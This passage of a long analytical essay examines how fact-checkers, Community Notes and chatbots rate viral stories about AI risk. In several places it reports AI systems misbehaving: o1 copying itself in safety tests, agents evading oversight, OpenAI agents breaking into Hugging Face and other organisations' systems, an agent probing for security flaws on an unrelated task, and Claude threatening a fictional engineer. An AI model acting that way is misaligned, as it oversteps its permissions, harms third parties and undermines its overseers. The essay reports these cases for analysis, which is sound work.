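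A label could lower concern about AI if readers apply it to the whole post. Concern could rise slightly if readers treat the unlabelled AI warnings in their feed as verified. Both effects could occur together and cancel out in an average, so a study that measured only overall worry about AI might miss them.

People who have seen several stories about escaping AI agents labelled "False" may also dismiss a later one that is true. Some extra suspicion is reasonable, but it becomes harmful if people doubt well-documented incidents as much as invented ones. The experiments on true headlines show that warnings can make people doubt accurate news, at least briefly, but they didn't test AI stories or the effect of seeing labels repeatedly over months.

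### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test these possibilities directly with several invented mixed posts, each containing an incident, a defensible capability claim and a dated prediction. They would need several because the result for one post might depend on a detail such as the port. They would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups.

| What the group sees | What the group is for |
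|---|---|
| An unrelated post | Shows what people believe without the story |
| The mixed post with no label | Shows how far the story changes those beliefs |
| The post labelled "False" | Tests the usual verdict |
| The post labelled "Missing context" | Tests the milder verdict |
| The post labelled "This incident did not happen. We did not rate the wider risk." | Tests a label limited to the event |

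Everyone would then estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely it is that the incident happened, that current AI systems can do what the post describes, and that the prediction will come true. They would also report how worried they are about AI in general, how much they support regulating it, how much they trust fact-checkers and how willing they are to share the post. Finally, they would rate an unlabelled AI story, to test for an implied truth effect.

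The most informative comparison is between the "False" label and the label that covers only the event. If both groups are equally sure that the incident never happened, but the "False" group gives lower estimates for the capability and the prediction, those readers would be applying the verdict on the event to the other claims too. A comparison with the group that saw an unrelated post is harder to interpret, because readers can reasonably lose some belief in those claims after learning that the incident was a hoax.

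Two weeks later, the same people would read two new reports, one about a real but little-known AI incident and one about an invented incident. If a label had made them better at telling true reports from false ones, they would believe the invented report less than other people do and the real one about as much. If it had made them distrust the whole subject, they would believe both less.

Ethics would limit this second stage. Coppock and colleagues could not be sure that everyone would return, so at the end of the first session they corrected the participants who had seen only misinformation. Researchers would also have to correct the group without a label, and probably the "Missing context" group, so the follow-up could cleanly compare only the two firmer labels and the group that saw an unrelated post.

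If estimates vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, the study would need about 565 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level. That makes roughly 2,800 people in the first session, plus more to allow for those who do not return. Detecting a quarter-point difference would take more than 200,000 people per group, but a difference that small would not justify choosing one label over another.

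## What should happen to a ruling when the technology changes?

A statement about what AI cannot do may be out of date within months, whereas a verdict that an AI incident never happened can stand for decades. The best-documented case of fact-checkers and a platform having to revise their rulings concerns the claim that the COVID-19 virus came from a Chinese laboratory.

### The virus and the laboratory

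On 15 September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the coronavirus was "a man-made virus created in the lab". PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire the next day. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, wrote that the virus's genetic structure "rules out" laboratory manipulation. Facebook labelled the clip of the interview false information.

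Funke's ruling treated the claim as impossible, but some of the experts it quoted were less certain. A World Health Organization spokeswoman called an animal origin "probable, likely". Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known expert on infectious disease, said the evidence was "very, very strongly leaning" against deliberate manipulation. The firmest source was a March 2020 journal article, in which biologists wrote that the virus was "not a laboratory construct".

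On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact removed the ruling from its database "pending a more thorough review". It explained in an editor's note that other researchers now disputed the assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus. PolitiFact now considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute" and kept the old article in full below the note.

Nobody had proved a laboratory origin in the meantime, but *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus* (Kim and Kertscher, 2021), which PolitiFact published the same day, described what had changed. Eighteen prominent biologists had just signed a letter calling for an investigation of both natural and laboratory origins. Some scientists also argued that the most skilled methods of altering a virus leave no trace.

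This argument weakened the main support for the 2020 ruling, the claim that alteration would leave a trace in the virus's genome. As with the missing news reports about the 29 dead scientists, the strength of the inference depends on how likely a trace would be if the virus had been altered. If, for illustration, 99 in 100 altered viruses would carry a visible trace, a clean genome divides the odds of alteration by 100. If only half would, it halves the odds.

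PolitiFact treated a nearly identical claim differently. Kertscher (2020), in *Pa. Rep. Scott Perry airs debunked claim that Wuhan lab ‘constructed’ coronavirus*, rated a congressman's version False. On 20 May 2021, three days after withdrawing the Yan ruling, PolitiFact added the same caveat about its sources but wrote that the claim "remains False". The congressman named the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which made his claim slightly narrower than the sentence by Yan that PolitiFact rated. But if the evidence left her claim in dispute, it could hardly show that his was false.

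On 8 February 2021 Facebook went beyond labels and began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It put this claim on the same list as the claim that vaccines cause autism, which researchers had tested far more thoroughly. On 26 May it stopped removing such posts, citing "ongoing investigations". Both decisions appear in updates to Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020).

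The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the ban and its reversal soon became part of a conservative worldview in which authorities on COVID were inherently untrustworthy. This is plausible, though it is a journalist's observation and not a measurement. The magazine also calls the policy a ban on "the lab-leak theory", although Facebook's wording covered only a man-made virus. A lab leak could also have involved a natural virus, for instance if a researcher caught it from an animal while collecting samples. So Facebook's critics remembered a broader ruling than the one it had made, much as readers may take a "False" rating on a story about a rogue drone to apply to the danger as a whole.

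The evidence has since moved towards an animal origin. In June 2025, after more than three years of work, a WHO panel of 27 experts concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals (WHO, 2025). It found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2025). Virologists point out that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market and that researchers found traces of the virus and of susceptible wildlife in the same part of it (Michigan Public, *Animal spillover?*, 2026). But nobody has found an infected animal there, and China has not shared information that the panel needed to assess the laboratory theory. Some US intelligence agencies lean towards an accidental leak with low to moderate confidence, and the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact.

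PolitiFact may therefore have been right about the virus in 2020, but it erred in treating experts' confidence at the time as settled fact. Its editor had seen this danger four months before the Yan ruling, writing in *Top 10 uncertainties about the coronavirus* (Holan, 2020) that because fact-checkers needed to correct falsehoods strongly, "sometimes the data limitations get lost in the discussion".

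### Which AI rulings have aged

The origin of the virus is a fixed fact about the past, and only the evidence about it changed. With AI systems, both the evidence and what the systems can do change. A fact-checker could correctly write that no AI agent has ever broken into a company unaided, and the sentence could become false a year later without anyone having made a mistake.

The 2023 rulings on the drone story have held up well because Dillard, Full Fact and Tuquero mostly kept to the event and added no reassurance of their own about military AI. All three repeated the statement that the Air Force had not tested armed AI in this way, and Full Fact included it in the verdict. That statement needs a date, because it covers the years up to June 2023. If the Air Force ran such a test in 2027, the statement would be out of date, but the 2023 story would still be untrue.

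Snopes' December 2024 headline on o1, with its assurance that it was "Not Time to Worry Just Yet", has aged worse. The evidence then came from artificial scenarios, which made it easier to dismiss. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing. In another case, an agent looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and started probing for security flaws, although its task had nothing to do with hacking.

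These incidents involved later systems, so they don't show that Snopes misjudged o1. They also don't settle how worried people should be. Jack Cable, a security researcher who helped document some of the cases, told Sabin that the hacks were "quite limited, quite rudimentary", but found it "quite concerning" that they happened at all. Still, someone who finds the Snopes headline today could take it as advice about current AI. The words "just yet" imply that the advice will expire but don't indicate when.

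PolitiFact's May 2023 answer of "No" to "Are we seeing a machine uprising?" has a similar weakness. The question is in the present tense, so someone who reads it in 2026 may think the answer is about 2026.

People who shared an invented incident may later say that events proved them right. The table uses three developments after the drone ruling to show why that is usually a mistake. The first has happened and the other two are hypothetical.

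| Later development | Verdict on the event | Statements about capability |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into a real company | Unchanged. The drone test still did not happen | "This only happens in artificial tests" is out of date |
| Air Force records show that it did run the simulation in 2023 | Has to change | Depends on what the drone did |
| New models stop evading oversight in tests | Unchanged | "AI models evade oversight" is out of date for those models |

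Only evidence about the drone test can change the verdict on it, even if later incidents support the wider argument people made with the story.

The last row shows that alarming statements can go out of date too. FactCheck.org's science desk dealt with a similar change in evidence on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump promoted against COVID. According to *When the Science Is Messy*, the desk's writers at first left open the possibility that the drug worked, then kept reporting on it for more than a year as good studies found that it did not.

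### How old verdicts keep spreading

A platform can attach one ruling to thousands of posts. According to Rosen, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts about COVID-19 in March 2020, based on around 4,000 articles by fact-checkers, or roughly 10,000 posts per article. In 95 percent of cases, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. This reach is useful against a hoax, but it also multiplies the effect of an outdated ruling. In its note on the Yan ruling, PolitiFact did not mention whether Facebook had removed the labels that depended on that ruling.

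Matching software can also put a correct label on the wrong thing. After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, someone altered a photograph of Trump with his fist in the air so that the Secret Service agents around him seemed to be smiling. Fact-checkers rated the altered picture, and Meta's software also labelled the real photograph because the two were almost the same. Kaplan, in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, said Meta had worked quickly to correct the mistake.

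The same could happen with two events that are years apart. Suppose fact-checkers rate the invented port post False in 2026, and in 2028 an AI system actually locks out the crane operators at a port. Someone might announce it by posting the old text or something very close to it, and the software could label the true report false within minutes. Meta could reduce this risk by having a person recheck an old rating about AI before the software applies it to a burst of new posts.

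Search results can keep a withdrawn verdict in circulation because they often show little more than a headline. PolitiFact added "Archived fact-check" to the start of the headline on the Yan article, but the headline still calls the claim a "debunked conspiracy theory". Someone who reads only the headline would not learn that PolitiFact now considers the claim in dispute.

Chatbots may repeat old verdicts for a different reason. Kaplan explained that their answers depend on their training data, so they are unreliable about later events. Meta's chatbot sometimes answered that the attempt on Trump's life had not happened. Similarly, a chatbot trained before May 2021 would have had no information about PolitiFact's change of mind unless it looked up the current page.

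### Revising a ruling that was right when published

The International Fact-Checking Network requires its members to publish a corrections policy and to correct their mistakes openly. But if a fact-checker reassured readers about a risk in 2024 and described the evidence accurately at the time, there may be no mistake to correct. A newsroom could then follow the rule and still leave up an article that misleads people in 2026, so fact-checkers need a separate practice for updating old rulings.

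The easiest remedy is to put a date in the capability statement itself, because readers may not notice the article's date, and quotations and screenshots leave it out. "As of December 2024, the evidence about o1 comes from artificial tests" keeps its date when copied. Fact-checkers should not add a date to the event verdict when the evidence against the event is strong. "As of 2018, no robots have killed 29 scientists in Japan" would suggest that the massacre might still turn out to be real.

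A fact-checker can also name the evidence that would change the statement. WHO has in effect done this for the origin of COVID-19 by asking China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. For o1, Snopes could have written that it would revise its assessment if an AI agent got out of a test and into another organisation's systems. The July break-in would then have met a condition Snopes had set in advance, so nobody could have accused it of changing its mind under pressure. Naming the evidence takes a sentence or two, although a fact-checker may need to ask an expert what the right condition is. Vague reassurances are best avoided partly because it is hard to say what evidence would show that the time to worry has come.

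Keeping the old text visible does little harm. Critics can quote the discarded verdict, but they can do that from screenshots anyway, and deleting the article would look like an attempt to hide it. The note should state what changed and when. Full Fact did this on a small scale with the drone article, adding a dated line at the end to explain that staff had added the Air Force's comment. A note at the top is better when the conclusion has changed, and the headline should change too.

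A promise to review a ruling may achieve little without a date. The PolitiFact page on Yan's claim still carries the notice from May 2021, with no result from the "more thorough review" it announced. But scheduled reviews take a lot of time. Suppose a newsroom publishes 30 rulings a year that include a statement about what AI can do, and reviews each one twice a year for half an hour. After three years it would have 90 such rulings, and reviewing them would take 90 hours a year, more than two working weeks for one person. Few small newsrooms could spare the time, and most of the reviews would find nothing to change.

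FactCheck.org's science desk saves work by keeping one page for each COVID vaccine and updating it as new information arrives. When experts disagree, the desk writes a question-and-answer article or a background story instead of a standard fact-check and reminds readers that the science can change, according to *When the Science Is Messy*.

A small newsroom could do the same with one page on what AI agents have done so far, in tests and outside them. Each ruling on a viral AI story would give a verdict on the event and link to that page for the wider record. After the Hugging Face break-in, the newsroom would have had to rewrite one page instead of 90. It would have to keep dated versions so that readers of an old ruling could see what the page contained when the fact-checker linked to it. Several newsrooms could also share the work, but an error on a shared page would affect every newsroom's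 rulings.

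## Do crowd-written notes and chatbots handle such claims better?

Crowd-written notes suit mixed claims better than a single rating, because a contributor writes a sentence instead of choosing a category. But X and Meta show only a small share of the notes people propose, often after most readers have seen the post. Chatbots answer immediately on any subject, but they make confident mistakes about recent news, and the companies that build them have a stake in what people believe about AI.

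### How X decides which notes to show

Contributors on X rate each proposed note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which X's software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. The software then fits a model that predicts every rating. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current version:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
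- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for people who are generous to most notes.
- i_n is the note term, which measures how helpful people find this note once the model has accounted for everything else.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two viewpoints match and negative when they conflict.

The software estimates each rater's viewpoint as a number, using past ratings rather than self-reported politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative numbers go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive numbers with right-leaning ones. If only like-minded people approve of a note, the model attributes their approval mainly to the matching viewpoints, so the note term stays low.

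X shows a note if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. The software pulls the estimates towards zero, and pulls the note term much harder than the viewpoints. Laprevotte calculates that this is equivalent to starting every note with about nine extra ratings that count as no support, so a note with k real ratings keeps only k ÷ (k + 8.97) of the note term it would otherwise have.

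Suppose contributors propose notes on the invented port post. For simplicity, assume the mean and the rater term add up to 0.3 for every rater, and that each rater's viewpoint is either −1 or +1.

| Note | One side | Other side | Note term before the pull | Note term after it | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 10 Helpful | 10 Not Helpful | 0.20 | 0.14 | No |
| Liked by both sides | 10 Helpful | 10 Helpful | 0.70 | 0.48 | Yes |
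| Liked by both, few ratings | 5 Helpful | 5 Helpful | 0.70 | 0.37 | No |

For the note that only one side likes, a note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5 fit the ratings exactly. The model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the side that likes it and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the others. If 18 of the 20 raters had come from the side that likes it, 90 percent of the ratings would have been favourable, but the note term before the pull would still have been 0.2.

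Good notes commonly stay hidden because they receive too few ratings, as the last row of the table shows. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every test in X's main model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44 percent received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

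Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes going further by publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes X has already shown. In a replay of past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, and a sample of raters found them about as helpful as notes that only X's system had published.

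Meta started from X's published algorithm, but it has not published its own version, so outsiders cannot check its threshold.

### Coverage, speed and effect

About 9 percent of the notes people propose on X are shown, on average 26 hours after the post, according to research that Laprevotte cites. On Meta, 6 percent are shown. X keeps counting ratings for two weeks, so a note can also disappear after it is displayed. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2 percent later lost their helpful status. Once a note became visible, people with views like the author's rated it more favourably, and people with opposing views less favourably. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to disappear.

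Coverage looks worse when researchers start from posts that professionals have already found false. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under its old American fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both figures can be right, since Meta's contributors may be adding context to many posts but rarely to the ones that AFP thought worth checking. The 3 percent figure is more relevant to an invented AI incident because it covers posts that somebody has shown to be false.

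Meta's other figures are harder to interpret. The company reports 1.4 million contributors, about 28 for each published note, and says that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. Mündges points out that readers may have to tap a "more" link to read the whole note, and that the number of viewers doesn't show how many saw the post before the note arrived. Unlike a professional's label, a note also doesn't carry over to copies of the post, so a widely copied hoax such as the robot massacre would get notes on only some copies.

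Notes reduce sharing considerably once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own Community Notes team, cites one study that found a 46 percent drop in reposts after a note appeared and another that found a 62 percent reduction in spread. The second study also found that a note about doubled the odds of an author deleting the post. But Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. If 80 percent of the reposts come before the note, a 46 percent cut in the rest lowers the total by only about 9 percent.

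Published notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 percent of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. However, contributors on X could look up years of published research on vaccines, and no such research exists for a new AI incident.

Research supports the Oversight Board's point that crowd-written notes rely on professional fact-checks. Miller and colleagues cite a comparison in which notes on common false claims tended to build on such fact-checks. The note on the 29 dead scientists did so too.

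### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes. Human contributors still rate the notes, and the same formula determines which ones appear. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception where Mantzarlis works.

The largest of these systems belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that runs X and makes the chatbot Grok. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the system wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown, while using only 22 percent of contributors' ratings. When another writer proposed a note on the same post, SpaceXAI's system proposed its note first 60 percent of the time. Among posts with a published note, 42 percent had no note proposed by a human.

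Li and Bakker provide the best independent evidence on the quality of AI notes. They built their own AI writer, ran it on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and shrank most on the right. Raters were more likely to say the AI notes cited good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative or biased.

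The experiment also found two weaknesses that matter for AI stories. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, such as the clips of robots running from the police, because the system had no specialised tools for detecting fakes. It also took jokes and opinions too literally, so a system like this might correct someone who shared the drone story with the comment "Literally, Skynet". When raters were not fully satisfied with an AI note, they marked it as "not needed" 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for human notes.

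SpaceXAI's system may be even less suited to open questions, because its designers trained it to write notes that raters will accept. It drops drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, checks the ratings of its proposed notes every minute, and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail. This saves contributors' time, but a careful note on a disputed capability claim is likely to divide its first few raters, so the system would tend to delete it or never propose it.

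X also began a hybrid system in February 2026. Grok drafts a note on a flagged post and contributors suggest changes, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). This could help with claims that mix an event with a risk, since a contributor could ask Grok to separate the two before the note goes to a wider vote.

### What people wrote about the drone and o1

Contributors on X proposed at least six notes on the drone story. One of them, stored in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023), began "There was no simulation" and went on to quote the correction, including the words "based on plausible scenarios and likely outcomes". It was the only one of the six that told readers anything about plausibility. The others dealt with the event alone:

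- A note from the early hours of 2 June, the morning after Vice's article, quoted the Air Force's denial.
- Another read, in full apart from its link, "The source behind this story has since noted that it never happened."
- A third, also in Birdwatch Archive, stated that "No system was trained, no simulation was run."
- The remaining two reported that a spokesperson had denied the story and that Colonel Hamilton had described an outside organisation's thought experiment.

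These notes avoid the main problem with PolitiFact's "False". Each one states what did not happen, so readers have little reason to take it as a ruling on whether armed drones are dangerous. The shortest ones resemble the event-only label suggested earlier, except that they don't mention the unrated risk. The third note is too confident. The Air Force could speak for its own tests, but Hamilton attributed the idea to people outside the military, and nobody had established what they had run.

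It is unclear whether any of these notes reached the public. The archive recorded the status of three of them early on 3 June, and all three still needed more ratings. One later collected nearly 50 ratings, so it may have appeared after that, but the note that mentioned plausibility had only four.

A note on o1 shows that the format can work well when a post describes a real event but leaves out context. In January 2025 a contributor responded to a post about the model copying itself by explaining that this had happened in safety tests, when the testers told the model to pursue its goal "at all costs". The contributor added, "When not given such a prompt, it never attempted to copy itself." This agrees with OpenAI's published figures, and the note linked to Transformer's corrected article. A fact-checker could improve it only by adding that copying was rare even with the instruction, occurring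 in 2 percent of runs. But Birdwatch Archive lists only five ratings for the note, and Miller and colleagues put the practical minimum for publication at ten.

### Agreement on open questions

People who disagree about AI can still agree on a note about an event. Someone who fears AI and someone who thinks the fear is hype can both accept that no port reported a lockout. They are less likely to agree on a note that adds "but AI agents have broken into real companies". The addition is true, but the first person will see it as useful context and the second as an attempt to defend the story. Contributors who want their notes published therefore have a reason to leave out what AI can do and the risk it poses.

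X's formula was not designed for this kind of disagreement. It gives each rater a single viewpoint, which mostly tracks left and right, but people within each political side disagree about AI. Suppose half of the left-leaning raters and half of the right-leaning raters in the earlier example find a note on AI risk helpful. The note's viewpoint is then zero, and its note term before the pull is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, the same as for the note that only one political side liked. The note fails, and the model scores it as mildly helpful rather than divisive.

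The opposite mistake is also possible. People who choose to rate notes about AI may worry about it more than other contributors do. If worried raters on both the left and the right approve of a note that overstates the danger, the model will count this as broad agreement. If most of the raters were sceptics, a note that understates the danger could pass in the same way. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens. Researchers could use X's public data to check whether raters split into consistent camps on notes about AI, and whether published notes draw support from both.

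A missing note on a blackout prediction is therefore not evidence of whether anyone found the prediction reasonable. Contributors may have regarded it as an opinion, proposed a note that few people rated, or disagreed with each other.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

A chatbot does not need anyone's agreement, and it can explain in one answer that the drone test never happened, that software agents have evaded oversight in other tests, and that nobody can yet settle the forecast. This format is close to a split ruling. The answer's accuracy depends heavily on how much reliable reporting the chatbot can find.

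Full Fact began testing chatbots on the claims it checks in February 2026. Shortly before publishing an article, its staff asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. In five months they identified 39 major errors, most of them about images and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, and a Gemini model wrongly called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated. Both kinds of error would matter for AI stories, where a fake clip of a robot attack may circulate in the same week as a real malfunction.

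The second round of questions showed how much the chatbots rely on professional fact-checking. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer once Full Fact's article was online. Other errors remained. Grok corrected a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

Full Fact does not report how many questions its staff asked, so its results do not give an error rate. The staff used developer access instead of the ordinary apps, and two of the Gemini models were from an older generation. Google said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". That may be because the website works better or because more fact-checks were online by then.

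Claims are hardest to check in the hours after a major event. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) collected chatbots' answers about the fatal shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Grok told users that video of the shooting was staged or edited and that Kirk was alive. It also named an innocent man as the suspect and attributed this to CNN, the New York Times and Fox News, none of which had reported it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, selected failures, so its examples don't show how often chatbots were right. Google said the vast majority of its answers on the subject were accurate.

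A chatbot that dismissed the Kirk video as satire could just as easily have dismissed the first reports of the Hugging Face break-in as science fiction.

Readers may also react badly to a chatbot's uncertainty. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks written by people. The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks had no significant effect on that gap, although it correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines.

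ChatGPT had trouble mostly with the true headlines. It confirmed only three of the 20, called four false and was unsure about 13. When it wrongly called a true headline false, readers' belief in it fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, though this rests on only two headlines. ChatGPT 3.5 is out of date, and current models can search the web, so its overall failure is weak evidence about chatbots today. The effect of uncertainty is more likely to persist, because it depends on readers. Someone who asks about the port story and is told "It is possible, but I could not confirm it" may come away believing it more. A chatbot should say plainly what it found about the event, such as "I found no report of this from the port or the local press", before it discusses what AI agents can do.

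### When a chatbot judges its own maker

The companies that make the most widely used chatbots appear in the stories people ask those chatbots to check. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic makes Claude, which threatened the fictional engineer.

A chatbot's bias could run in more than one direction. A company may want its chatbot to play down an accident it could be sued over. It may also gain from an answer that makes its models sound powerful, as people who suspected OpenAI of staging the hack pointed out. It could also favour harsh answers about a competitor. A chatbot could become biased unintentionally by relying on the company's own account, which was wrong at first in the case of the Georgia election data.

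SpaceXAI owns X, makes Grok and uses Grok models to write half of the notes that people see on the platform. Notes by other authors also draw on Grok. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6 percent of human notes cited Grok's X account as a source, and their own AI writer used Grok to gather its evidence. If Grok were biased about SpaceXAI, a reader could see the same bias in a chatbot's answer, an AI-drafted note and a human note, and mistake them for three independent opinions.

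There are some safeguards. Human raters decide which notes appear, and SpaceXAI has published the note writer's code and prompts, so outsiders can look for instructions that favour the company. But reading the prompts would not reveal a bias that a model acquired in training. Raters are also a weaker check on claims about events inside a company, since they usually have no other source to compare them with.

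No published study appears to have measured whether chatbots judge claims about their own makers differently. The errors that Full Fact and NewsGuard collected concern wars, politics and fake images, and show no pattern that would benefit a chatbot's maker. The conflict of interest is a reason for caution, but it has not yet been shown to bias chatbots' judgments.

Researchers could test whether chatbots favour their makers by giving each company's chatbot the same identically worded set of true and false claims about incidents at several AI companies. They would need to compare the chatbots with one another, because claims about one company may be harder to check than claims about another. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly denies 20 percent of the real incidents at OpenAI and 10 percent of those elsewhere, while the other chatbots wrongly deny 15 percent and 10 percent. Then 5 points of ChatGPT's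 10-point gap come from the difficulty of the OpenAI claims, and the other 5 would be evidence that it favours its maker. The researchers would need to make the same comparison with invented incidents, to catch a chatbot that exaggerates what its maker's models can do. Until someone runs such a test, a fact-checker who uses a chatbot on an AI story can choose one from a company that the story does not involve, and then open the sources it cites.
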